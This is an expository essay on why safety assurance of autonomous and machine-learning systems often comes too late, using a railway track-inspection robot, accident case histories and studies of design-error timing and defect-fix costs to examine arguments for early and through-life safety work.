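# Why safety assurance of autonomous and machine-learning systems comes too late, and what early and through-life engagement can do

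## Safety assurance and machine-learned components

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers do this for aircraft, trains, reactors, medical devices and other machines whose failure can injure or kill. Many of these machines now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A camera system that detects pedestrians is a typical example. Older safety methods handle the mistakes of learned components badly, and engineers who work on these components often complain that safety is considered only after the purpose, data and architecture are settled. A railway inspection robot is a simple example of how safety assurance works and where a learned component fits into it.

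### A robot on the track

After heavy rain or an earthquake, Japanese railway staff walk the line to look for collapsed track bed and mud on the rails. These patrols expose them to follow-on accidents and, lately, to bears, according to Response.jp's *線路点検AIロボットで実証実験の予定 Preferred RoboticsとJR東日本が共同開発* (2026). The railway company JR East and the manufacturer Preferred Robotics have been developing a robot for the job since April 2024 and have tried it on six lines. JR East (2026) describes a prototype that weighs about 100 kg, runs along the track at up to 15 km/h and can manage gradients of up to 35 in 1,000. It detects objects about 30 m ahead with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Software helps to spot obstructions, and staff in an office decide whether anything on the line would endanger a train.

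*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a British counterpart to the Japanese machine. The British machine was a discussion case at a 2024 meeting in Manchester between researchers and six UK regulatory and assurance bodies. It patrols a section of track with LiDAR and cameras, looks for landslips and overgrown vegetation, and reports them to a central server. If the Japanese machine were given this task, the standard safety process would run roughly as follows.

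The engineers begin with hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of a system that can, in some circumstances, lead to harm. For the robot, one hazard is standing on a line that is open to trains. Another is moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance. A less obvious hazard arises when a landslip lies across the rails but the office screen shows a clear line. Nothing has broken and the robot is unharmed, but people on a train an hour later could be hurt. An analyst who draws the system boundary around the robot alone will miss that hazard. Partly for this reason, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, starts risk assessment with a definition of the system that covers its purpose, its interfaces (including human ones), its surroundings and the assumptions behind the analysis.

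The next step is to assess risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot makes 200 patrols a year, that one patrol in a hundred meets a landslip, that the detector misses one landslip in ten, and that staff watching the video catch half of those it misses. Unreported landslips then occur 200 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Somebody has to judge whether that is tolerable. The Office of Rail and Road accepts three ways to make this judgement: applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already proven in use, or estimating the risk explicitly, as in this example. The first two may not be available for a robot with a learned detector. Participants in the Manchester workshop complained that autonomous robots lack established standards and benchmarks.

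Safety requirements turn the assessment into something a designer can build to. For example, the robot must stop before it reaches a person on the track. At 15 km/h it covers 4.2 m every second, so if braking starts one second after detection, about 26 m of the LiDAR's 30 m range remain. Stopping within that distance takes a gentle deceleration of v²/2d, or about 0.34 m/s². On a descent of 35 in 1,000, however, gravity accelerates the robot by about 0.34 m/s², so the brakes must supply twice as much deceleration, even on wet rails and with worn parts. The requirement therefore depends on the gradient limit, and it will be wrong if an operator later uses the same robot, unmodified, on a steeper line.

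During design, the engineers first try to remove a hazard altogether, for instance by running the robot only on lines closed to trains. They rely on warnings and procedures last. They also decide which functions to give to a learned component. Telling a landslip from a heap of old ballast probably needs one, but an emergency stop may not, since a fixed rule can apply the brakes whenever the LiDAR detects something in the robot's path.

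*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, makes the usual distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks that the engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks that they built the right system. For a patrol robot, braking trials on a wet slope are part of verification. Validation has to establish whether the robot finds what a patrol on foot would have found, which it could fail to do even after passing every braking trial.

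Then the robot enters service, and its operator maintains it, watches for faults and near misses, and checks whether the assumptions made beforehand hold on the production line. Engineers rarely complete these steps in a single pass. A new requirement changes the design, which introduces new hazards, and the engineers have to repeat earlier steps.

### Safety cases, operating conditions and reliability

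This work usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The robot's safety case has a main claim, for example that the robot can patrol a given line without unacceptable risk to staff, trespassers or trains. Narrower claims, one for each hazard, support the main claim, and each is backed by evidence such as brake trials, detector tests and training records for the office staff. The argument matters as much as the evidence, because readers need to see why a particular test supports a particular claim, and to object if it does not.

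The invented figures above also show how assurance differs from risk assessment. Risk assessment produced the estimate of one unreported landslip a decade. Assurance has to justify the numbers behind that estimate, including who measured the one-in-ten miss rate, on what kind of landslip, and in what light. If the miss rate came from dry summer footage and the robot goes out after autumn storms, the arithmetic is still correct, but there is no longer good reason to trust the estimate.

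A safety case therefore has to state the conditions under which it applies. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work (places, weather, speeds, users) its operational design domain. The idea comes mainly from automated driving, but railways have had a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, since 2025. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the idea with a small industrial case, a model for finding defects in photographs of welds. The experts in that case set limits on image brightness and allowed the camera view to rotate by up to 30 degrees either way and the piece to sit up to 5 mm out of position.

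JR East's gradient limit could form part of a similar list for the robot, along with limits on fog, snow and darkness. The gradient limit is easier to enforce than the fog limit. An operator can read a gradient off a map before the patrol starts, but the robot has to detect fog through sensors that fog impairs. The National Academies point out that if a learned component detects such conditions, it can wrongly judge whether the system should be running. Even inside the domain, the robot may encounter something unexpected, such as a fallen drone or an unfamiliar maintenance trolley.

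Reliability and safety are different properties. A reliable machine performs its required function under given conditions for a given time without failing. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each property without the other. An autonomous car with a flat battery in a garage is safe but unreliable, while an industrial robot working beside people without safety sensors may be reliable but dangerous. The track robot could also be reliable but dangerous. It might complete every patrol for a year without breaking down, yet report a clear line each time it passed a kind of landslip that was absent from its training data. Stopping the robot does not always make it safe either, because a robot that halts on a line open to trains is an obstruction.

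### How developers make a learned component

Nobody can write satisfactory rules for recognising a landslip in a photograph, because wet clay, shadow and disturbed ballast look too much alike. Developers train a model instead. They first define the task by specifying the input (an image, perhaps with LiDAR data), the output (a yes or no, a box around each landslip, or a label for every pixel) and what counts as a landslip. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), a suite of data sets and tests for railway vision, divides the field into five tasks, including finding the rails, detecting objects and marking out vegetation.

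Next the developers collect data. In supervised learning, the natural method for a task like this, each training image comes with a label, the answer the model should give. People usually label the images by hand, and they overlook objects, place boxes badly or pick the wrong category. Landslips are also rare, so the developers may have to stage or simulate some, and a model that does well on simulated mud can do worse on real mud.

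To train a model, developers choose a formula, the loss function, that scores the model's errors on the training data. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (millions or billions of numbers) to reduce that score. If the formula counts a missed landslip the same as a false alarm, and 99 images in 100 show clear track, a model that never reports a landslip will score well because it is right 99% of the time. Developers can correct for this by giving missed landslips more weight. This is a safety decision, whether or not a safety engineer is involved. Choosing the training images is also a safety decision, because they define much of what the model should do, as a written specification does for an ordinary component.

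Developers test a model on labelled data held back from training. The two measures that matter most for inspection are recall, the share of real defects that the model flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real defects. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published results from a trial of AI inspection of train exteriors, which had targets of 100% recall and at least 30% precision. The team would therefore accept up to seven false alarms in every ten flags to avoid missing a defect. Inspection of underfloor images achieved 100% on both measures. For the roof, one set-up achieved 100% recall and 60% precision, while the other found 89% of the defects and raised nineteen false alarms for every correct one.

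Even a model that finds all 30 defects in a test could have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, since a model that bad would find all 30 about one time in twenty. Machine learning also tolerates far more error than safety-critical software does. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, as the National Academies note, whereas software standards for critical subsystems call for failure rates below one in a billion. The units differ (errors per image in one case, failures usually per hour of operation in the other), but the gap is too large for any conversion to close, so the rest of the system has to operate safely despite the detector's mistakes.

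At release, the developers package the trained model with the rest of the software and install it on the robot. Retraining repeats the process with more data or better labels. In the Japanese trial, a separate function that remotely confirmed which trains had entered the depot succeeded 72% of the time against a target of 100%. The team planned to adjust the function's parameters and retrain the model.

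### Frozen, reissued and self-changing models

A frozen model keeps the parameters it had at release throughout its service life. It is the easiest kind of model to assure because the model in service is the same one that was tested. But the railway around it changes as vegetation grows, a contractor lays paler ballast, or the operator fits a new camera. The data the model receives in use then differs from the data it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift, and a frozen model cannot adjust to it.

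Developers can instead retrain the model at intervals and reissue it. This deals with known shifts, but each release is in effect a new component. A version that has learned to recognise pale ballast may have become worse at recognising wet clay, and only new tests will reveal this. Morozov and colleagues report that specialists at a 2024 workshop on autonomous systems similarly called for rigorous automated testing of over-the-air software updates, because an update can make a system less stable or less secure.

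A model that learns in use changes its own parameters during operation, with no release in between. If the robot learns what normal track looks like from its own patrols, it might never notice a slope that creeps a few millimetres a week, because each patrol makes the slope's new position part of what is normal. The model on the track is then no longer the one the engineers tested before release, so a safety case has to rest on limits on what the learning can change, or on checks that run alongside it. One robot can combine all of these arrangements, for example with a frozen obstacle detector and a landslip detector that the maker reissues every spring.

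### Who takes part

Developers choose the data and train the model, while safety engineers analyse the hazards, write the safety requirements and assemble the safety case. The two groups may work for the same company, but they usually come from different professions. The National Academies found little contact between the two communities and real differences in method and culture. The National Academies also want a separate team to verify and validate a learned component using test data it gathers itself, so that a gap in the developers' idea of a landslip is not repeated in the test data.

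British railway law assigns the remaining roles. Whoever wants to change the main line, often a train operator or the manager of the track, is the change's "proposer" and is responsible for its safety. A manufacturer can be the proposer of a new product, and an operator that later buys the robot for a particular route becomes the proposer of a new change. If the change is significant for safety, the proposer must appoint an independent assessment body, which may be an in-house unit if it meets the criteria. This body examines how the proposer managed the risk, but it does not approve the robot and cannot challenge the proposer's decision on whether the change was significant. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, supervises operators and track managers and may check how they reached such decisions. These are the rules as the regulator explained them in December 2024, but *Guidance on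 the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, mentions an updated regulation due in 2026.

The process exempts vehicles that a train operator runs within a possession, a stretch of line closed to normal traffic for work, where general health and safety law applies instead. It applies once a vehicle leaves the possession to run on the main line. A robot that spends its first two years in possessions might therefore not be independently assessed until after its developers have collected the images, fixed the labels and trained the detector.

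## What it means for safety work to come late

Whether two years is too long depends on what the developers decide in that time. Suppose an assessor notices that all the training images come from dry summers. If the developers are still planning their data collection, they can arrange to take images in November too. If they have already trained the detector and sold forty robots, the best control for the same hazard is no longer available, and the more likely remedy is a rule that keeps the robots in the shed after heavy rain, when the railway most needs them.

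Safety work is late when earlier decisions have already closed off the best available control for a hazard. A control is any measure that removes a hazard, or makes harm from it less likely or less severe. Designers usually rank controls from removing the hazard, which is best, down to warning people about it. A closed-off control is usually still possible, but it would take so much work that the team settles for a worse one. Suppose a safety engineer wants the image labels to separate wet clay from disturbed ballast. Before labelling starts, this takes one paragraph in the labellers' instructions, but once 200,000 images have been labelled, relabelling them at an illustrative 30 seconds each would take nearly 1,700 hours. A team close to release will probably make the detector more sensitive instead and accept the false alarms.

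Safety work can be more or less late in this sense, and how late it is depends on the hazard. The same team can be on time for the brakes and late for the landslip detector. The time since a project began is a poor measure of lateness. If the company signed the camera contract in the first week, an engineer who joins in the second is late for every hazard that depends on the camera. An engineer who joins after eighteen months of feasibility studies, with nothing bought or trained, may not be late for any hazard. Project phases are not a much better measure, because they differ between projects. *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2018) sets out the plans of a working group of safety engineers, which declined to impose its own lifecycle model because developers use so many different ones. Every lifecycle contains decisions, so a definition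 based on decisions works for all of them.

Anyone who calls safety work late has to name a control the team could have used and the decision that ruled it out. Without both, the criticism may rest only on hindsight.

### Four kinds of lateness

Safety work comes late when it begins after the decisions it should have shaped. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find this pattern in proposals for safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In established safety practice, they write, a safety case grows with the system from the start of development to decommissioning. The frontier AI proposals mostly treat it as a justification for release, which developers write once the model exists. By then the developers have finished pre-training, one of the stages at which they could have limited the model's ability to help someone build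 a chemical or biological weapon. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where engineers argue that a system is safe because of decisions they took throughout its development, and testing is one step in that argument. However, their evidence comes from published proposals, and a safety case written late does not prove that the safety work was late, since a developer may filter its training data for safety reasons long before anyone writes the case.

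A hazard is discovered late if reasonable effort would have found it earlier. In June 2022 more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them manually. That September another robotaxi stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, recount both and suggest that the cars in the street might have done better to drive on to a parking space before stopping. Anyone with a street map could have foreseen that a car stopped on the tracks would block a streetcar, so if the developers learned of this hazard only when it happened, they discovered it late. But an outsider cannot rule out that they already knew of it and had judged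 the risk tolerable.

Late action leaves a known hazard without adequate control for longer than necessary. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed in the cold, a danger that some people at NASA and its contractors had known about, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The longer nobody acts on such knowledge, the fewer controls remain. Engineers can redesign a seal if they have years, but on the morning of a launch managers can only postpone it, and after lift-off nobody can fix the seal. Kroll and colleagues also give the medical example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in its design led operators and regulators to discount one incident after another.

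Lapsed assurance is a safety case that no longer describes the system or the conditions in which it runs. For example, a fleet of autonomous cars may have driven ten million kilometres without a serious crash when its maker sends out new driving software. Alexander and colleagues argue that the old mileage is then no longer evidence of safety. Nobody can tie any part of the mileage to a particular part of the design, so a change anywhere in the design undermines all of it. The maker could have tested the new version before sending it out, but it loses that control once the cars are running the software.

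These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Kroll and colleagues hold that, in the disasters they review, people knew the hazards well beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. This challenges the case for early engagement. If late action is the main problem, bringing safety engineers in sooner may only produce earlier warnings that managers ignore. The objection has force, but it rests on famous disasters, whose investigators searched the files for warnings. Such cases provide little evidence about hazards that nobody recorded, and they exclude projects in which an engineer removed a hazard during design and no disaster followed.

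### Poor safety work and slow regulation

Bad safety work can do the same damage as late safety work. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same work would have led to a better outcome if it had been done a year earlier. If so, timing was at fault. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well on a military tanker, the KC-46, and that this was enough evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways on the airliner, pilots did not learn of the differences, and fatal accidents followed. Boeing's argument would have been just as weak a year earlier. The assurance had not lapsed either, because the tanker evidence had never described the airliner.

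Safety engineers have names for some of these failings. "Paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues warn against, is a safety case used merely to rubber-stamp a decision, which a team can do from its first day. "Shelf-ware" is a safety case that nobody opens after release. It involves both poor work and lateness, because a neglected safety case goes out of date as soon as the system changes.

Slow regulation is a separate delay from late safety work. Thieme and colleagues list new technology outpacing procedures among regulators' difficulties. But a developer can remove a hazard years before any rule requires it, or start safety work late even when the rules are up to date. An old rule sometimes even keeps a safety control in place. Norwegian law, for example, required a planned self-driving bus in Stavanger to carry an employee with a brake button. This example comes from a white paper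 for the first IWASS workshop, held in 2019, part of the same series as Thieme and colleagues' proceedings.

### Two hard cases

A team can start early and still miss a hazard. Kroll and colleagues describe a machine-learning model used in the United States to help allocate care to high-risk patients. Its developers used each patient's health-care costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients there spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that using costs this way hid it.

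The best control was a different stand-in, but the developers had ruled it out by the time the hazard was discovered. Reasonable effort would probably have revealed the problem sooner, since comparing costs with illness across groups of patients requires medical records but no trained model. The discovery was late even though the work had not started late. The people who chose the stand-in were already thinking about bias, so doing the same analysis earlier would have changed nothing. Early engagement is not enough unless the people engaged know what to look for. Kroll and colleagues do not mention a safety engineer on the project, so we cannot tell from this case whether one would have noticed the problem.

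The other difficulty is that some hazards cannot be known before operation. Alexander and colleagues think safety arguments are bound to be incomplete for this reason. They imagine self-driving cars from rival manufacturers that are each acceptably safe alone but produce dangerous traffic when they meet, much as simple trading algorithms have together caused sudden market crashes. Taken literally, the definition above would count safety work as late as soon as such a hazard appeared, because the manufacturers would have settled their designs long before. Safety work on every novel system would then inevitably be late, and the term would no longer be useful.

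A control therefore counts as available only if it was technically feasible and reasonable effort would have shown that it was needed. On this reading, the makers are not late when an unforeseeable hazard first appears, but they can become late soon afterwards if they learn of it and do nothing. What counts as reasonable effort also changes over time. By 2017 researchers had reported tricking a car's vision system with small stickers on road signs, so no team since then can call that hazard unforeseeable.

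Early safety work can still prepare for hazards that nobody can identify yet. Designers can have the system record what it senses and does, provide a way to withdraw it from service, and make its model replaceable, all of which are harder to add later. These measures partly address the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hardest to foresee early on, when it is easiest to change.

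### The argument in five premises

The argument for earlier and longer safety work can now be set out as follows.

1. Early choices in a project limit the controls that remain later.
2. In a system with learned components, these choices include the data and the training.
3. Protection that engineers add afterwards does not fully make up for those choices.
4. Changes after release, in the system or around it, make safety evidence expire.
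5. Developers' own practice largely decides when safety engineers join.

The conclusion is that safety work should run from concept to retirement. Premises 1 to 3 support starting early. If protection added at the end were as good as protection designed in from the start, developers could train first and think about hazards afterwards without making the system less safe. Premise 4 supports continuing the work through to retirement. Premise 5 is about who would have to change and does not support the conclusion. Conventional projects also make binding early choices, and their evidence also ages, so the claim that lateness does more harm in learned systems than in conventional ones depends mainly on premises 2 and 3.

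All five premises are empirical, although the first two are partly true by definition. Any decision rules something out, but how hard it is to reverse is an open question. Premise 1 would fail if teams could revisit a system's purpose or architecture late with little effort or expense, and still control its hazards as well as teams that had considered hazards from the start. Likewise, a learned component gets its behaviour from training by definition, but that behaviour might be easy to correct. Premise 2 would no longer support the argument if a short round of retraining reliably removed a dangerous behaviour, whatever data the developers had started with, because their choice of data would then constrain them no more than a line of code does.

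Premise 3 would be false if systems with late additions were as safe and as useful as systems whose designers planned for the hazard. Alexander and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they are. A conventional monitor can restrain a learned component, but it is hard to give strong guarantees and still leave the component enough freedom to do its job. They also describe a hypothetical medical system that analyses a scan and then orders a new image, starts a treatment with unpleasant side effects, or gives the all-clear. Each answer does some harm when it is wrong, so a monitor that rejects the system's answer has no safe one to fall back on. A track robot on a closed line can simply stop, which suggests that the premise is stronger for some systems than for others.

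Human supervision may not prevent accidents either. In 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian it had detected 5.6 seconds before the crash. Thieme and colleagues explain that the car did not correctly predict the pedestrian's path or slow down, and that the design relied on the driver, who was looking at her phone.

Premise 4 would be false if results from one version reliably predicted how the next would behave and the operating environment stayed the same. The environment of a safety-critical system generally does change, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) assumes that it does so throughout the system's life in service. It is less clear how quickly evidence stops being valid. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, recommend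 a baseline safety case for one fixed version of the software, including its training data. They say only that later changes *may* invalidate it, and that whether each update needs a new safety case will probably depend on how critical the system is and how complex its operation is. This is milder than Alexander and colleagues' verdict on mileage, but the two positions are compatible, because mileage becomes invalid all at once when nobody can divide it up, whereas the results of a brake trial can remain valid after a landslip detector is retrained.

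Premise 5 is about organisations, and comparing them could refute it. If companies under the same rules all brought in safety engineers at the same stage, and all changed that stage when the rules changed, regulation would look like the main cause of the timing.

The five premises are not enough to support the conclusion, because it recommends a course of action. Early analysis takes skilled people's time, and a team may discard much of the analysis when the design changes. Someone could accept every premise and still think the benefit too small to justify that time, so the conclusion depends on the size of each effect as well as its direction.

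### Expert opinion on early involvement

IWASS has endorsed versions of this argument since it began. The B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences, an American research centre, runs the series with European universities. Attendance has been by invitation since the first meeting, which brought together 47 experts in Trondheim. The white paper for that meeting called for safe solutions in the design phase and for monitoring of risk in operation.

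The 30 participants at the 2022 workshop in Dublin concluded that risk specialists must join early in the design process, "which is not always the case". They also wanted verification and validation to begin earlier and safety evaluation to continue throughout a system's life. Drawing on the first three workshops, Utne, Thieme and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges and Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* that risk management has to drive both early design and operation. The 2023 workshop in Southampton, with 39 participants, focused on the safety case. Correa-Jullian and colleagues report that developers should begin it in early design, well before certification, and should word its assumptions so that they can be checked against operational data. The 2024 workshop in Kraków put more emphasis on operation, and Morozov and colleagues record calls for continuous monitoring and for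 learning from near misses.

All of this is expert opinion, and none of the workshops measured how often risk specialists arrive late or what happens when they do. "Not always" could describe one project in ten or nine in ten. The 2022 proceedings merge the views of three discussion groups, so readers cannot tell how many participants agreed. The meetings also don't independently confirm one another, because several of the same researchers organised successive meetings. Many of these researchers specialise in risk and reliability, so they could be expected to want a larger role for risk specialists. But the participants also included people from industry and regulatory agencies, who have first-hand experience of projects.

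The 2024 Manchester workshop on inspection robots gathered similar opinions from a different group. Its host, a research partnership between the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, aims to stop assurance from being "an afterthought", but that phrase is the host's own, not a finding of the six UK regulatory and assurance bodies that attended. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the participants' contributions included the view that a safety case is vital from the early stages of design. It should contain a systematic hazard analysis and show that the designers considered several solutions before choosing one. If safety engineers join after that choice, the team can still describe the alternatives but can no longer weigh them. The organisers kept the answers anonymous, so readers cannot tell which of the six bodies held this view, or how many.

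At Southampton, Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF presented more systematic evidence from interviews with 36 experts from 18 companies that develop safety cases. The published summary lists documentation, insufficient communication and argumentation as pitfalls, but not late involvement.

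## How early design decisions limit later safety measures

Safety experts agree that they should join projects early, but their agreement does not show that joining early makes a difference. The first premise of their argument is that early design choices limit which safety controls remain available later. This premise applies to engineering in general, so evidence from helicopters, chemical plants and ordinary software can test it.

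### The order of precedence for hazard controls

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment also known as MIL-STD-882E, ranks hazard controls in five steps, from most to least effective, and calls the list an order of precedence:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe.
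3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an automatic brake, that interrupt an accident as it develops.
4. Add devices that warn people of the danger.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A team starts at the top of the list and moves down when a step is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough, and it often ends up with several controls for one hazard. The Department of Defense does not let a team record a hazard as eliminated because it has provided training or protective equipment, which are in the fifth and last step. It also tells teams to avoid relying on that step alone if an accident could kill or permanently disable someone. U.S. Air Force safety instructions still refer engineers to this list.

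The ranking is based mostly on reasoning. A warning works only if someone notices it, understands it and reacts in time, whereas eliminating the hazard protects people without relying on anyone's attention. The ranking is still a rule of thumb, since a good automatic brake may protect people better than a weak design change.

The standard asks teams to reduce risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so what is "feasible" depends on when a team acts. A team following the standard faithfully could choose a redesign if it addressed a hazard in the third month of a project, but a warning light if it addressed the same hazard in the thirtieth.

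### One hazard at three stages

The track inspection robot has hazards that involve no machine learning. Suppose it runs on the rails and its motors hold it on a slope only while they have power. If the battery fails on a gradient of 35 in 1,000, the robot rolls away. Ignoring friction, it reaches 30 km/h, twice its normal top speed, after 100 m and about 24 seconds. At that speed, it would hit a track worker with the energy of a 100 kg weight dropped from 3.5 m.

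At the concept stage, every control is still available. The railway could install fixed cameras on the steep stretches and keep the robot on level ones, which would eliminate the hazard. The designers could make the robot much lighter, or drive its wheels through a worm gear, which the motor can turn but the wheels normally cannot. They could fit a brake with springs that clamp it shut whenever the power fails. They could add a siren with its own battery, and the railway could forbid staff from working downhill of the robot.

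By the end of detailed design, the company has ordered motors, gearboxes and batteries, and the railway has planned its patrols around a robot that climbs. Switching to fixed cameras would now mean starting a different project. The motors and battery largely determine the weight, so the robot cannot be made much lighter. A worm gear wastes more energy than the gears the company has ordered, so it would need a bigger battery, which would not fit in the body. The spring brake is still possible if there is room for it on an axle, and the siren and the staff rule are about as easy to introduce as before.

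Once forty robots are in service, fitting the brake means withdrawing each robot, modifying it and repeating the braking trials. The siren takes less work, and the railway can issue the staff rule in an afternoon. The railway can still use the strongest control, which is to eliminate the hazard on steep lines immediately by keeping the robots off them. But then people have to walk those lines after heavy rain again, which the robots were meant to prevent.

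The stronger controls tend to become impractical first because more of the design depends on the choices they would change. The battery, the body and the patrol plan all depend on the gears, while almost nothing depends on the siren. However, a warning may need a sensor that nobody left room for, and a dangerous software function can be easy to delete even late in a project.

*Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety* (Jones, 1987), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes several cases from a 1984 study of military aircraft by the Logistics Management Institute, an adviser to the Pentagon. In one, the designers of the CH-47D transport helicopter had replaced its single cargo hook with three, to hold loads more securely. A safety engineer realised that if one hook stuck while the others opened, the crew would probably lose control of the aircraft. The team redesigned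 the hooks so that all of them opened or none did.

The Pave Low helicopter had a hazard that was harder to fix quickly. A safety engineer found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. Two other types of aircraft used the same system. As an immediate control, certain low-level missions were banned until engineers had corrected the systems.

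A late control can also be as strong as an early one. One project manager removed a valve from a helicopter's crash-resistant fuel system to save money, then put it back after an accident showed it was needed. The valve presumably worked as well as it would have from the start, but crews had flown without it in the meantime. Delay exposes people to risk in this way even when the eventual fix is cheap and complete.

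### The claim that 70 to 90 per cent of safety decisions come early

Advocates of early safety work often quote a figure for the share of design decisions affecting safety that are made early in development. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, writes that 70 to 90 per cent of these decisions are made during concept development, requirements definition and architectural design, but gives no source. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives 70 to 80 per cent, attributes the estimate to the defence community and places all of these decisions in the early concept stage. A diagram in the same paper gives 80 per cent and credits Frola and Miller, who wrote the 1984 study from which Jones took the helicopter cases.

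Both the range and the stages therefore differ between accounts, and neither paper describes anyone counting decisions. Frola and Miller's study is unlikely to contain such a count. In the passages Jones uses, they argue from case histories and the cost of lost aircraft, and they note that nobody formally records the successes and failures of system safety.

Counting decisions would also require a rule for what counts as one decision. Positioning 300 bolts could be one decision or 300, so analysts could get very different percentages by dividing the same work differently. The figure is best treated as a guess, based on experience, that many of the important choices come early. Even a correct count would not show how hard those choices are to reverse, which premise 1 depends on.

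In *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*, Kidam and Hurme (2012) examined 284 accidents involving equipment such as pipes, reactors and storage tanks, and found at least one design error in 79% of them. They recorded 526 errors and estimated when each arose by matching it to the tasks engineers do in each phase of a plant's design. Preliminary engineering, in which engineers choose the process and the main equipment, accounted for 22% of the errors. Basic engineering, which settles the process data and the first layout, accounted for 32%, and detailed engineering for another 32%.

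These figures do not fit the stronger version of the claim. Even if all of the remaining 14% came from the research that precedes preliminary engineering, only 36% of the errors would have arisen before basic engineering. Including errors from basic engineering, which overlaps with what Leveson calls architectural design, raises the share to at most 68%, just below the bottom of her range.

However, a study of accidents counts errors rather than decisions, so it leaves out the early choices that engineers got right. Kidam and Hurme also defined errors broadly, counting one whenever an accident report recommended changing the design or the operating procedures. They add that errors in fundamental choices, such as the chemical route, are more severe than others and can cause further errors in later phases. But a third of the errors arose in detailed engineering, so a safety engineer who worked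 only on the concept would have missed them.

### The cost-of-delay curve

A well-known claim is that the later a team fixes a mistake, the more the fix costs. Textbooks show this as a curve that climbs steeply from requirements through design and coding to testing and use. The software engineer Barry Boehm published the classic version in 1981, using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On the larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold even before delivery. The usual explanation is that later work builds on the mistake. One wrong sentence in a requirements document can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user manual, all of which have to change.

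Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind the curve and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. For example, a 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine supporting studies, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

Menzies and colleagues found other evidence from real projects, but it was mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that on large projects a fix after delivery cost more than a hundred times as much as an early one. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, by contrast, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Outsiders can no longer check the data in most of these cases.

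Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time and record the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. To estimate the effort per fix, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. This can exaggerate the effort of late fixes, because a long test that finds only two defects adds hours to the estimate for each. If anything, the method should have made it easier to find that later fixes take more effort.

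They found no such effect. Errors in requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix during requirements review and 10 minutes during unit testing, when developers test single pieces of code. The median was 33 minutes during integration testing, when they combine the pieces, and 24 minutes during system testing. The time needed for slow fixes did not rise steeply either. Nine in ten fixes took no more than 42 minutes in requirements review and no more than 126 in system testing. The only statistically significant difference was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit testing. Fix times varied so much that the statistical tests could have missed a twofold or threefold rise, but they are very unlikely to have missed a hundredfold one.

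The study has important limits as evidence about safety. Its data stop at delivery and do not account for how serious each defect was. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, making it much smaller and shorter than the development of an aircraft. The sample included some aviation and medical-device projects, but too few to analyse separately.

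Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in high-assurance software and in systems with complex architectures. They mention an aircraft carrier, whose basic design may be too expensive to change after a bad early decision. Developers can still keep revising the software for its radar displays, as long as the interfaces are well defined.

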